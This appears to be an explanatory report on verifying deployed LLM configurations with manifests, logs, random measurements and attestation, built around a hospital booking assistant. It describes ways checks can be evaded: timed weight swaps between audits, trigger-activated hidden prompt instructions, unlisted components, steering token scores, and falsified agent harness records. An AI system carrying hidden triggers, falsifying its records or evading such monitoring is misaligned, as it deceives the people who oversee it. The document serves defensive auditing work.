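Many different configurations can give the same reply, so replies are weak evidence of which one is running. A manifest check compares digests instead. It can reveal a change before any patient gets a different answer, but only if the manifest covers the component that changed.

### Comparing one component at a time

The check needs two manifests: a declared one, which the hospital keeps from the day of approval, and a measured one, which somebody takes from the running system. Su and colleagues pass a system if

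h(declared[c]) = h(measured[c]) for every component c in the manifest

where h is the hash function. A single mismatch fails the system. The table shows an invented check of the booking assistant, with the first six of each digest's 64 characters.

| Component | Declared digest | Measured digest | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit checkpoint | 6b1e0d | 6b1e0d | Yes |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 90c4f7 | 90c4f7 | Yes |
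| Adapter "booking" | d2285a | d2285a | Yes |
| System prompt | 17fb3c | 17fb3c | Yes |
| Tool manifest | 5e77b0 | a91c42 | No |
| Sampling settings | c80d16 | c80d16 | Yes |
| Loading runtime and launch settings | 3f6a9e | 3f6a9e | Yes |
| Filters (an empty list) | 4f53cd | 4f53cd | Yes |

The mismatch shows that the tool manifest changed. To find out how, the hospital would ask the supplier for the current tool manifest, confirm that it hashes to a91c42, and compare it with the approved copy. It might then find the new sentence "always offer the private clinic first". If the whole bundle had a single digest, the check would also have failed, but the hospital would have had to search all eight parts for the change.

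This rule covers only the components on the approved list, so all eight digests could still match if the supplier loaded a second adapter. The model loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring the set of file names to match the approved manifest before it checks each digest.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard format for manifests of model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of files with a hash for each, plus one digital signature over the whole list. The signature lets a recipient check who published the list and whether anyone has edited it since. The recipient can still leave files out of the check, so coverage depends on the verification command as well as on the signed list. IBM's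 instructions for verifying its Granite models, for example, sensibly skip two paths that belong to the version control system.

*Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that starts the open-source runtime llama.cpp on a local computer only if the model file has the declared size and SHA-256 digest. The program also removes inherited environment variables that could change the runtime's settings. Fisa points out that a match does not establish that the manifest is accurate, or that nobody replaced the file between the check and the runtime opening it. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* avoids the second problem by reading each file into memory, verifying those bytes and building the model from them without opening the file again.

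### DIB-Bench

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, DIB-Bench, to compare manifest checks with tests of a system's outputs. They made one unaltered deployment and six altered ones, each with a change to one of the manifest's six components. They gave every deployment 120 synthetic tasks of five kinds: questions about supplied facts, decisions to allow or deny a request under a policy, choices between tools, attempts to extract a secret, and early-warning probes (canaries).

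They repeated this for three pairs of models, with three random seeds each. The nine runs, each with seven deployments and 120 tasks, gave 7,560 scored examples. The pairs were Qwen2.5 14B and 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first model in each pair was the declared one, and the second replaced it in the model substitution test.

Four evaluators then scored the outputs. Two applied fixed rules that look for expected text, with one set stricter than the other. The other two, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, are language models that judged quality. The table gives the percentage of outputs each evaluator accepted and the percentage of examples that passed the manifest check.

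| Deployment | Standard rules | Stricter rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano | Manifest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Different model | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Unauthorised text in the system prompt | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Restricted tool made to look safe | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Altered retrieval rules or documents | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
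| Altered dependency record | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Output modified after generation | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 | 0 |
| Mean of the six altered deployments | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 0 |

The manifest check flagged every altered example, identified the right component each time, and raised no false alarms on the unaltered deployment. The output tests missed most alterations. Stricter rules accepted fewer altered outputs, but they also rejected 14.6% of the unaltered ones. An operator who required at least 90% of a deployment's outputs to pass would approve four of the six altered deployments under the standard rules, but would reject all six, as well as the unaltered one, under the stricter rules.

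Output tests worked when a task happened to probe the altered behaviour. On the secret and canary tasks, none of the modified outputs passed the standard rules. On tasks about choosing tools, 64% of outputs from the deployment with the altered tool passed. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model replaced a 7-billion-parameter one, 85.6% of outputs passed the standard rules, but only 38.3% passed the stricter ones. In the Llama pair, the substitute scored higher than the declared model (100% against 92.8%), so a hospital that watched only for falling scores would have missed that substitution.

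Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano, acting as a judge, to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system that deviated from its declared policy. It flagged unaltered outputs about as often (54.0%) as outputs from the deployment with the altered prompt (52.6%). They also tried fingerprinting, which infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions. With 40 questions, it picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But fingerprinting identifies only the model, so it could not detect the other five alterations, which left the model unchanged.

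The pattern was similar on public benchmarks. The unaltered deployment passed 100% of a set of function-calling problems and solved 27.7% of GSM8K's mathematics problems, while altered deployments scored 99.9% and 27.6%. On 16 multi-step banking tasks, altering the prompt raised the success rate from 43.8% to 50%, a difference of one task. Substituting the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered it to 25%, so a large loss of ability was visible without a manifest.

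### Do stronger judges notice less?

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, but this trend depends on GPT-5-nano alone once acceptance of unaltered outputs is taken into account. They rely on the acceptance rate for altered outputs, which rises from 88.6% with standard rules to 89.3% with Qwen3-8B and 94.1% with GPT-5-nano. That rate is a poor measure by itself, since an evaluator that accepted everything would appear unable to detect tampering, whatever its ability. The gap between the acceptance rates for unaltered and altered outputs is more informative. It is 9.0 percentage points for the standard rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so by this measure Qwen3-8B separates the two slightly better than the rules do.

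Nearly half of the rise from the standard rules to GPT-5-nano comes from one alteration, which modified outputs after generation. The altered dependency record adds nothing to the comparison because it changed only a description of the software, which no evaluator could have detected from the text.

It is also unclear how strong these judges were. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning switched off and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the JudgeBench benchmark, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the correct labels. Qwen3 8B scored 0.289 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875, so DIB-Bench's judges may be much weaker than the best. Larger or newer judges are also not consistently better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7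 to 32 billion parameters and found a reliable improvement only in the first step, to 4 billion. It found none across four successive MiniMax models. A trend across two judges from different companies is therefore weak evidence about judges in general.

When the alterations are actual mistakes, stronger judges often catch more of them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted faults in the work of AI research agents and counted how often a judge scored the original above the faulty copy. Qwen3-8B did so for 14.5% of the faults in final reports and 3.8% of those in tool use, while GPT-5-mini did so for 43.5% and 34.8%. Larger models were not always better. Qwen3-32B caught only 1.5% of the tool-use faults, fewer than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

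These results are compatible with DIB-Bench, whose alterations mostly left the answers correct. A quality judge that accepts a correct answer from the wrong system has followed its instructions. Better judges may help the hospital find bad answers, but there is no reason to expect them to recognise an unapproved configuration that produces good answers.

### Components outside the manifest

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the manifest check's perfect score, because each alteration changed one of the six components that the software hashed and nobody tried to forge the measured manifest. To test the limits of this result, Su and colleagues made four further changes to a Qwen2.5-7B deployment, using 120 tasks for each.

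| Change | Covered by the manifest? | Outputs that changed | Manifest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | 33.3% | Passed |
| Instruction inserted through the chat template | No | 77.5% | Passed |
| System prompt reworded | Yes | 0% | Failed |
| Small version update of a dependency | Yes | 0% | Failed |

The check passed both changes that affected behaviour and failed both that did not. With other models and seeds, the changes that the check did not cover altered between 15.8% and 100% of outputs, and the check passed every time.

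Su and colleagues propose a fuller manifest for published evaluations. It adds digests of the chat template and the resolved prompt, and records how the evaluator obtained each digest, for example from the operator's statement or from hardware that signs its measurements. The manifest has no separate entry for sampling settings, even though raising the temperature changed a third of the outputs in their own test.

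The list of relevant settings can be very long. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators record the engine and its version, the versions of the graphics software, the attention code, the precision of the weights and cache, the batch policy, the output length limit, the stopping rules and the order of requests. The hospital could approve a digest of the batch policy, but not of the batch that a patient's request joins, because that batch varies with traffic.

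The manifest also needs an entry for the software that surrounds an agent, often called a harness. It assembles prompts, handles failed tool calls, shortens long histories and controls when the agent stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. A manifest that listed the model, prompt and tools but omitted the harness could match both setups.

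A publisher's signature can also fail to cover the file being run. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that publishers usually sign the full-precision weights, while many people run a quantised file that someone else made from them. A digest of the hospital's 4-bit file would reveal later changes to that file, but it would not be evidence that the file came from the publisher's weights.

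### Mismatches without harm

One way to get that evidence is to repeat the conversion and compare digests, but the digests can differ even when the original conversion was honest. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. None recorded the full software environment used to produce the files, and the format has no field for it.

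They then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M. The missing details included a compiler setting that determines whether a multiplication and an addition are done in one step and rounded once, or done separately and rounded twice. After they supplied that setting and, for some models, a more detailed list of the precision used for each part, seven of eight quantised files matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors and five of eight on ARM processors. A mismatch with a rebuilt file may therefore come from the compiler rather than from tampering. This problem can be avoided with one compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%.

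Routine operations cause other mismatches. *RIVA* (2026), a paper about cloud infrastructure, lists manual hotfixes, automatic scaling and emergency repairs among the reasons running systems diverge from their declared state. Bugs can also leave settings missing from the start without producing an error. If the supplier fixed a crash by changing a launch setting, the next check would correctly fail, even if the change was harmless.

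Su and colleagues therefore treat a mismatch as a change for a person to review. The reviewer should be careful about calling a change harmless. Rewording the system prompt changed none of the decisions on DIB-Bench's tasks, but other tasks can be far more sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which equivalent prompt formats differed by up to 76 points in accuracy and the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat were about 45 points apart. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites a study showing that paraphrasing can reverse the ranking of two models.

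The medical evidence concerns older models and reworded questions, so it applies only indirectly to system prompts. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a model that correctly diagnosed chronic lung disease, then chose fluid in the lungs after the question's sentence structure changed. If the supplier rewords the booking assistant's prompt, the hospital should rerun its medical questions before it accepts the new digest.

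### Harm that appears only on a trigger

Su and colleagues also tested an altered system prompt that made the assistant misbehave only when a user's message contained a trigger. On the ordinary tasks, which had no trigger, the Qwen2.5-7B version always made the same decision as the unaltered system and had the same rate of harmful outputs, 13.3%. On 58 separate test messages with the trigger, the rate was 81.0%.

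| Deployed model | Harmful outputs on triggered messages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% |

The manifest check caught the alteration because the manifest included the system prompt. When the researchers made a similar change through a component outside the manifest, the system passed both the check and the ordinary tasks, but 86.2% of its outputs on triggered messages were harmful.

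They attribute the differences in the table to capability, reasoning that a more capable model follows the hidden instruction more reliably. That is plausible, but only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. Llama 3.1 8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5 7B but produced far fewer harmful outputs, so something other than size must also matter.

### How many outputs a test needs

A theorem in the same paper limits what any test of outputs can achieve, whether it uses rules, judges or fingerprints. It measures the difference between two systems by total variation distance. For a given request, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of outputs. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never give the same output. Let *e* be the average distance over the requests a tester might send. A test's advantage is its chance of raising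 an alarm on the altered system minus its chance of raising one on the unaltered system. With N independent samples,

advantage ≤ N × e

This is because we can link the two systems' random choices so that their outputs agree as often as possible. The outputs then differ on a random request with probability *e*. Over N requests, the probability of any difference is at most N × e, and a test cannot distinguish the systems when all their outputs agree.

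Suppose *e* is 0.001 and the hospital tolerates false alarms in 5% of tests. One request gives an advantage of at most 0.1 percentage points. With 100 requests the limit is 10 points, so the hospital would detect the change at most 15% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, it would need an advantage of 85 points, which would take at least 850 requests.

The true number may be much larger than 850. The second half of the theorem states that a suitable test exists whenever *e* is above zero, and its proof gives a sufficient number of samples for an error rate of at most δ:

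N ≥ (2/e²) × ln(2/δ)

For *e* = 0.001 and δ = 5%, that is about 7.4 million requests. The proof also assumes that the tester knows which outputs to count, but a hospital looking for an unknown change doesn't know this.

The gap between 850 and 7.4 million exists because total variation does not determine how fast evidence accumulates over many samples, as *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes. A different measure does. If p and q are the two systems' probabilities for each combination of request and output, the squared Hellinger distance is

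H² = Σ (√p − √q)²

and the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/H², up to constant factors, a known result that Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, extend to a wider range of error rates. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives the link between the two measures: H² lies between e² and 2e. For *e* = 0.001, the number of samples is therefore somewhere between the order of 500 and the order of a million.

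Two changes to the booking assistant show both ends of this range. In the first, one reply in 1,000 recommends a private clinic, which the approved assistant never does. One such reply is enough to prove that the assistant has changed, and the hospital has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 3,000 requests. In the second, the approved assistant opens half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and the altered one uses "Hello" 50.1% of the time. *e* is 0.001 in both cases, but the hospital would need about a million replies to detect the second change.

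If *e* is exactly zero, no number of samples is enough. Su and colleagues put their triggered alteration in this class because all 120 decisions on the ordinary tasks matched, but that does not establish that *e* is zero. If one decision in 1,000 differed, 120 random tasks would still all match 89% of the time, and even at a rate of 2.4% they would all match about once in 20 attempts. The wording can also differ when the decisions match. For the other two models in the trigger experiment, at least 96.6% of decisions matched, so up to about four of the 120 could have differed.

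The value of *e* also depends on which messages the tester sends. It may be zero for messages without the trigger and large for messages with it. If the tester sends random messages, it takes on average at least 1/ρ of them to include the trigger once, where ρ is the share of messages that contain it. If that share were one in 10,000, the hospital would have to send about 10,000 messages to see one triggered reply. A manifest check could detect the same alteration without any test messages if the manifest covered the altered part and the measured digest came from the prompt in use.

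## Why a record of declared changes misses undeclared ones

A manifest check requires access to the running server. The hospital has only the supplier's change log, which lists the changes that the supplier's staff and software have entered since approval. If the log has no entry about the adapter, it is tempting to conclude that the adapter is still the one the hospital approved. The following argument explains why that conclusion is unsafe:

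1. The contents of the record depend only on the changes that people or software report to it.
2. Nobody reports an undeclared change.
3. The record therefore has the same contents whether or not an undeclared change took place.
4. So nobody can tell from the record alone whether one took place.

A record built only from reports misses undeclared changes because, by definition, nobody reports them. The only assumption open to dispute is that the record depends entirely on reports. The proposed remedies are meant to make that assumption false by adding evidence that doesn't require anyone to declare a change.

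### Two hospitals with the same log

Suppose the supplier runs the same booking assistant for two hospitals, Northside and Southside, and their logs are identical.

| Date | Entry in both logs | Adapter at Northside | Adapter at Southside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Hospital approves adapter version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| 9 November | New phone number in the system prompt | Version 1 | Version 1 |
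| 16 November | No entry | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| 30 November | Supplier completes its monthly review | Version 1 | Version 2 |

An auditor who reads only the logs has to give the same answer for both hospitals when asked whether the model is still version 1. Either answer is wrong for one of them, because Northside still runs version 1 and Southside does not.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A rule for judging claims from records is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. If two possible histories produce the same records, and a claim is true in one history and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Their examples are actions such as sending an email, but the proof relies only on the records matching, so it also applies to adapters.

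No number of accurate entries could prove the claim that the log lists every adapter change, but Southside could disprove it with reliable evidence that version 2 had answered even one patient.

The absence of an entry can still be useful evidence that nothing changed if you know how reliably people report changes. Suppose the supplier changes the adapter in 10% of months, and its staff log 95% of those changes. Then 90% of months have no change and 0.5% have an unlogged change. In a month without an entry, the chance of a change is therefore 0.5/90.5, or about 0.6%, compared with 10% for months overall. But the 95% has to come from outside the log, for example from comparing past entries with measured configurations. It also describes staff who are trying to report changes, so it doesn't apply to somebody hiding one.

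### What a good log contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that would let investigators reconstruct every reported change. In one example, an imagined assistant drafts doctors' visit summaries. Some months after launch, a safety office notices late follow-ups after abnormal test results and needs to know which version each doctor was using, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved them. In many organisations this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

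Their log puts technical events and human decisions in one sequence.

| Kind of entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Deployment completed | The version that went live, with the place and time |
| Rollout changed | Which users receive the version |
| Serving configuration changed | Prompt template, sampling settings, retrieval and tools |
| Approval | Who authorised a step, for what purpose and why |
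| Risk waiver | An exception to the usual controls, with its limits |
| Attestation | A person's statement about licences, data or completed tests |

Each entry also has a time, an author and identifiers for the model and the deployment. An organisation can add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment goes live.

Ordinary deployment software can write many of these entries automatically, which makes honest omissions less likely. The researchers built a small Python library to demonstrate this, although they have not yet studied how auditors would use it. Even so, if an engineer loads an adapter with a command that isn't connected to the log, no entry appears. Ojewale and colleagues describe the resulting timeline as "complete relative to the stored log", which leaves open whether the stored log is complete.

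### Intact logs and complete logs

Many logs use a hash chain to protect their entries. Each entry's digest covers both the entry and the previous digest:

digest of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

If someone edits the entry for 9 November, its digest changes, and so does every later digest. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch.

The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can edit an entry and recompute all the digests after it. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. An auditor can rule out these changes by replaying the chain only if they also have the latest digest from another source. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log is true only under that condition. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes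 a system that authorises AI agents' tool calls, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the digest can expose a privileged user who rewrites the system's entire log.

If the supplier emailed the latest digest to the hospital every evening, it could not rewrite older entries unnoticed. Signing the log instead would not prevent this, because the supplier holds the signing key and could sign a rewritten log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that an append-only log that an organisation runs for itself does not remove the need to trust that organisation.

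All these measures protect only existing entries. The supplier loaded version 2 at Southside without making an entry, so it didn't have to alter any digest, signature or evening email. Financial auditors likewise test separately whether recorded events happened and whether all events were recorded.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even a signed log can omit an important change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

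### When the system writes its own record

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what outsiders can learn from a record written by the system it describes. It examined 16 frameworks for agent harnesses, which usually also log what the agents do. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that they wrote themselves, and the other 13 had no such log.

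The researchers then gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happened without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records were missing rejected replies, either for this reason or for one other.

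Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Three language models and a panel of people looked for single alterations in copies of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The models could usually follow the records, though, since they correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74 to 91% of runs.

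Adding a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. They looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records. In their cleanest test, for which they fixed the comparison rules before the runs, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended the list of exceptions.

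A second record may also miss an undeclared change, depending on what it covers. In one experiment, the harness told the model that a failed test had passed. The log of messages between them contained the same false result, and only the log of the programs run showed that the test had failed.

The second record must also be independent of the first. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran eight short accounting tasks three times with each of two models, then deleted tool calls from the 48 records. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly because the same calls were missing from each. Comparing them with a second record, made as each tool finished, exposed every deletion. But the same process produced both records, so an event missing from both could have gone undetected.

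Dai and colleagues assume that the operator of their test system is honest. To check this, they obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the log exactly. The hospital has no third party that could provide such copies, because the supplier runs the model itself. A log of messages also would not identify which adapter produced each reply. An outside company that stored the adapters could log every download, but the supplier could still load a copy from its own disk.

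### Measuring again at random times

An auditor with access to the server could repeatedly compare the measured configuration with the approved one. Suppose the auditor measures it at one random moment in each hour. If the supplier loads version 2 for ten minutes within an hour and then restores version 1, the chance of catching the change is one in six. If the supplier does this in n separate hours, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (5/6)^n.

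| Length of each change | Chance of catching one | Repetitions for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 6 | 17 |
| 1 minute | 1 in 60 | 179 |
| 2 seconds | 1 in 1,800 | About 5,400 |

Hourly measurements are good at finding updates that someone forgot to declare, because the next check would detect a permanent change. They can miss a change that lasts two seconds, which may be long enough to answer one patient.

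Checks at fixed times are easier to avoid than checks at irregular times. *ERASMUS* (2017), a design for small unattended devices, computes irregular measurement times from a secret key and stops other software on the device from reading the timer. But a supplier that controls the whole server can read the timer unless protected hardware prevents it.

Even when an outside auditor's request is unpredictable, the supplier may have time to restore version 1 before answering. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* that malicious software can similarly erase itself as soon as it detects a request for a measurement.

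One solution is a hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes that time in its next signed measurement. If software changed the memory and then restored it, the contents would be correct, but the recorded time would show the auditor that the memory had changed since the last check. The component was built for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. A server with gigabytes of weights on a graphics processor would need a different implementation.

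### Checking the file and using the file

If the runtime measured the adapter at every load, nobody would have to guess when it might change. But if the runtime checks a file and then reopens it to load it, somebody can replace the file in between. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* measures how much this matters for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers compared their own loader, which builds the model from the checked bytes, with one that computes the same digests but then has the inference software read the file again. They replaced the base model's weights at different moments.

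| Test | Loader that keeps the checked bytes | Loader that reopens the file |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement before the check | Rejected the file | Rejected the file |
| Replacement after the check | All 180 outputs unchanged | All 180 outputs changed |
| Files on a read-only system | Same outputs as the other loader in all 144 pairs | Same outputs as the other loader in all 144 pairs |

Replacing files after the digest check changed every output of the second loader, even though the check had passed. Making the files read-only solved the problem for both loaders, and the service failed to write to them in all 24 attempts. Keeping the checked bytes added little or nothing to the loading time. The medians were 6.2 and 5.6 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

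A correctly loaded adapter may still have no effect. In the same system, the real adapter with its scale set to zero produced 144 outputs identical to those without an adapter. At the normal scale, all 144 differed from the outputs without an adapter. A measurement at load should therefore include the adapter's scale as well as its digest.

The measurement also has to remain valid after loading. vLLM and SGLang can replace adapters and weights in a running server, so the bytes that were loaded may no longer be in use when the service answers a patient an hour later. The service in this experiment avoids the problem by holding one adapter and refusing any request to load another. A supplier using this design would have to start a new instance for every update, which would give the hospital a clear moment to ask for a new measurement.

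### Checking before and after a request

For services that need live updates, the auditor could measure the configuration immediately before and after each request. Khatchadourian did this for the 48 accounting runs, and the digests of the models on the server matched the expected values before and after every turn. But the requests named the models by tags, which can be redirected to other weights, and Khatchadourian concedes that the checks do not establish which weights served an individual request.

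The following sequence would pass both checks:

| Time | Event | Tag leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | First check | Approved weights |
| 12:00:01 | Supplier redirects the tag | Other weights |
| 12:00:02 | Patient's request | Other weights |
| 12:00:05 | Supplier restores the tag | Approved weights |
| 12:00:06 | Second check | Approved weights |

An accident is unlikely to reverse itself within six seconds, so these checks are strong evidence against ordinary mistakes but weak evidence against deliberate changes by someone who knows when the checks happen. Requesting the weights by digest instead of by tag would prevent an accidental redirection, but someone could set up the server to accept the digest and use other weights anyway. Detecting that substitution would require the software that computes the reply to identify the weights it is using, and the hospital would need a reason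 to trust that software.

### Making every change pass through the log

A more ambitious remedy is to prevent the supplier from changing the configuration without creating a log entry. The log would then include changes even if nobody reported them.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes something similar for groups of AI agents. It places recorders at five points an agent has to go through to act, such as calls to a model or a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 8 disappears, an auditor can see the gap between 7 and 9. This check covers only channels that pass through a recorder. If an agent has another channel, actions taken through it get no number and leave no gap.

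The booking assistant has many such channels. The supplier can load an adapter by command, replace the adapter's file and restart the server, or let a plug-in download a new adapter. It can also send new weights over the network or direct patients to a different server. A log attached to the loading command would record only the first of these. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confirming a claim about everything an agent did would require something such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

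Someone has to prove that the record can't be bypassed. Dai and colleagues came close to proving this by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program. No outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. The restriction worked because the people who set it up were not the ones under suspicion.

If the supplier sets up the gateway, the statement "there is no other route" is a claim about the server's configuration. The supplier could open another route without declaring it, just as it could change an adapter. A second log of changes to the gateway could also miss undeclared changes. To verify the claim, the hospital needs something the supplier cannot alter, such as hardware that enforces the restriction and reports on it.

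### Steering without new weights or text

Some changes leave no new adapter or prompt to measure. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how an operator can steer a model while it generates text. The operator can add a vector to the model's activations, or change the scores of possible tokens just before the runtime picks one:

new score of token v = s(v) + λb(v)

Here s(v) is the model's own score, b(v) is a bonus or penalty, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the assistant is choosing which clinic to name, and scores the public clinic 3 and the private clinic 2. At temperature 1, it names the private clinic 27% of the time. If the supplier's software adds 1.5 to the private clinic's score, that rises to 62%.

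Steering the model with added scores would not change the resolved prompt or the digests of the checkpoint, adapter, system prompt and tool manifest. The digest of the serving code might change if the supplier wrote the steering into that code. But if another program supplied the scores with each request, no digest of a file on the server need change. This is an extreme case of the unlisted components that passed Su and colleagues' manifest check.

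Testers cannot identify steering as the cause from outputs either. If p(v) is the model's usual probability for a token and q(v) is the probability the operator wants, setting the steering term λb(v) to ln(q(v)/p(v)) produces exactly q. This works for any q that assigns probability only to tokens the model could already have produced. Another model, with different weights and no steering, could also produce q. A tester might notice that the assistant had begun to favour the private clinic, but could not tell from its answers whether the supplier had retrained or steered it.

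Camargo shows that such steering is feasible but presents no evidence that major providers use it to promote products or political views. Related techniques are already used for other purposes. Some watermarking systems, for example, slightly change token probabilities so that software can later recognise AI-written text.

Camargo proposes a signed statement with digests of the weights, steering rules, sampling settings and serving code, along with a log of every change to the steering rules. Like the supplier's change log, this log would miss undeclared changes unless the serving software blocked any rule not in it.

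### Who made the change and what they control

How useful each remedy is depends on how the change happened. An honest error may be a forgotten log entry or a bug, like the one that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in Claude Code. In either case, nobody is trying to defeat the checks, and the change usually lasts until someone notices it.

An insider may use their access to part of the system to avoid a review, as an xAI employee apparently did with one of Grok's prompts. An outside intruder may start with less access, but could gain administrator rights and then alter the log or the measuring software. Both are easier to catch if a separate team with its own passwords keeps the log and takes the measurements.

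An operator that conceals its changes controls the server, the log, the signing key and usually the measuring software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers resellers that serve the promised model but alter its configuration, so a customer who asked only whether the model was genuine would truthfully be told that it was. The paper's experiments cover 26 such alterations, including added system prompts, different sampling settings and shorter output limits.

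| Remedy | Honest error | Insider or intruder | Operator hiding a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log entries | Helps if the change goes through the logging software | Helps if they cannot go around that software | Little help |
| Latest log digest held by an outsider | Exposes accidental damage to old entries | Exposes edits to old entries | Exposes edits to old entries, but not omissions |
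| Random measurements | Good at finding lasting changes | Helps if they cannot control the measurement | Helps only if the operator cannot delay or fake the answer |
| Loading the checked bytes | Prevents accidental use of another file | Prevents replacement after the check | Helps only if an outsider can verify the loader |
| Checks before and after each request | Good at finding lasting changes | Can miss a brief replacement | Little help |
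| One route for all changes | Prevents forgotten entries | Helps if they cannot open another route | Helps only with outside proof that no other route exists |

The hospital can reasonably ask its supplier for automatic entries, nightly digests and random measurements, because errors are probably the most common cause of undeclared changes and these measures require few resources. If it suspects the supplier itself, it should also ask who operates each check, because a measurement program that the supplier controls on its own server can return the approved digest no matter which adapter is in memory.

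## What trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can establish

The hospital would not have to trust the supplier's measurement program if the server's processor took the measurements and signed them with a key the supplier could not read. Signed evidence of the software and data a machine has loaded is called an attestation. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, an area the processor protects even from the machine's operator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, so an operator can run ordinary software inside them.

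### From startup to a signed report

Attestation begins with a measured startup. The protected hardware computes a digest of the first program to run, the firmware. The firmware computes a digest of the next program before starting it, and each later program does the same for its successor, up to the operating system's kernel. The digests go into registers, small stores that software can update only by this rule:

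new value = H(old value || digest)

The symbol || means the two are joined end to end. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, the registers that TDX updates this way start at zero and use SHA-384 as H.

Real register values have 96 hexadecimal characters, so this example uses small numbers. Suppose H multiplies the old value by 31, adds the digest, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The digests are 12 for the kernel, 45 for the loading runtime, 83 for the approved adapter, and 60 for another adapter.

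| Entries, in order | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, runtime, approved adapter | 12 | 417 | 49 |
| Kernel, approved adapter, runtime | 12 | 455 | 192 |
| Kernel, approved adapter | 12 | 455 | None |
| Kernel, runtime, other adapter | 12 | 417 | 26 |

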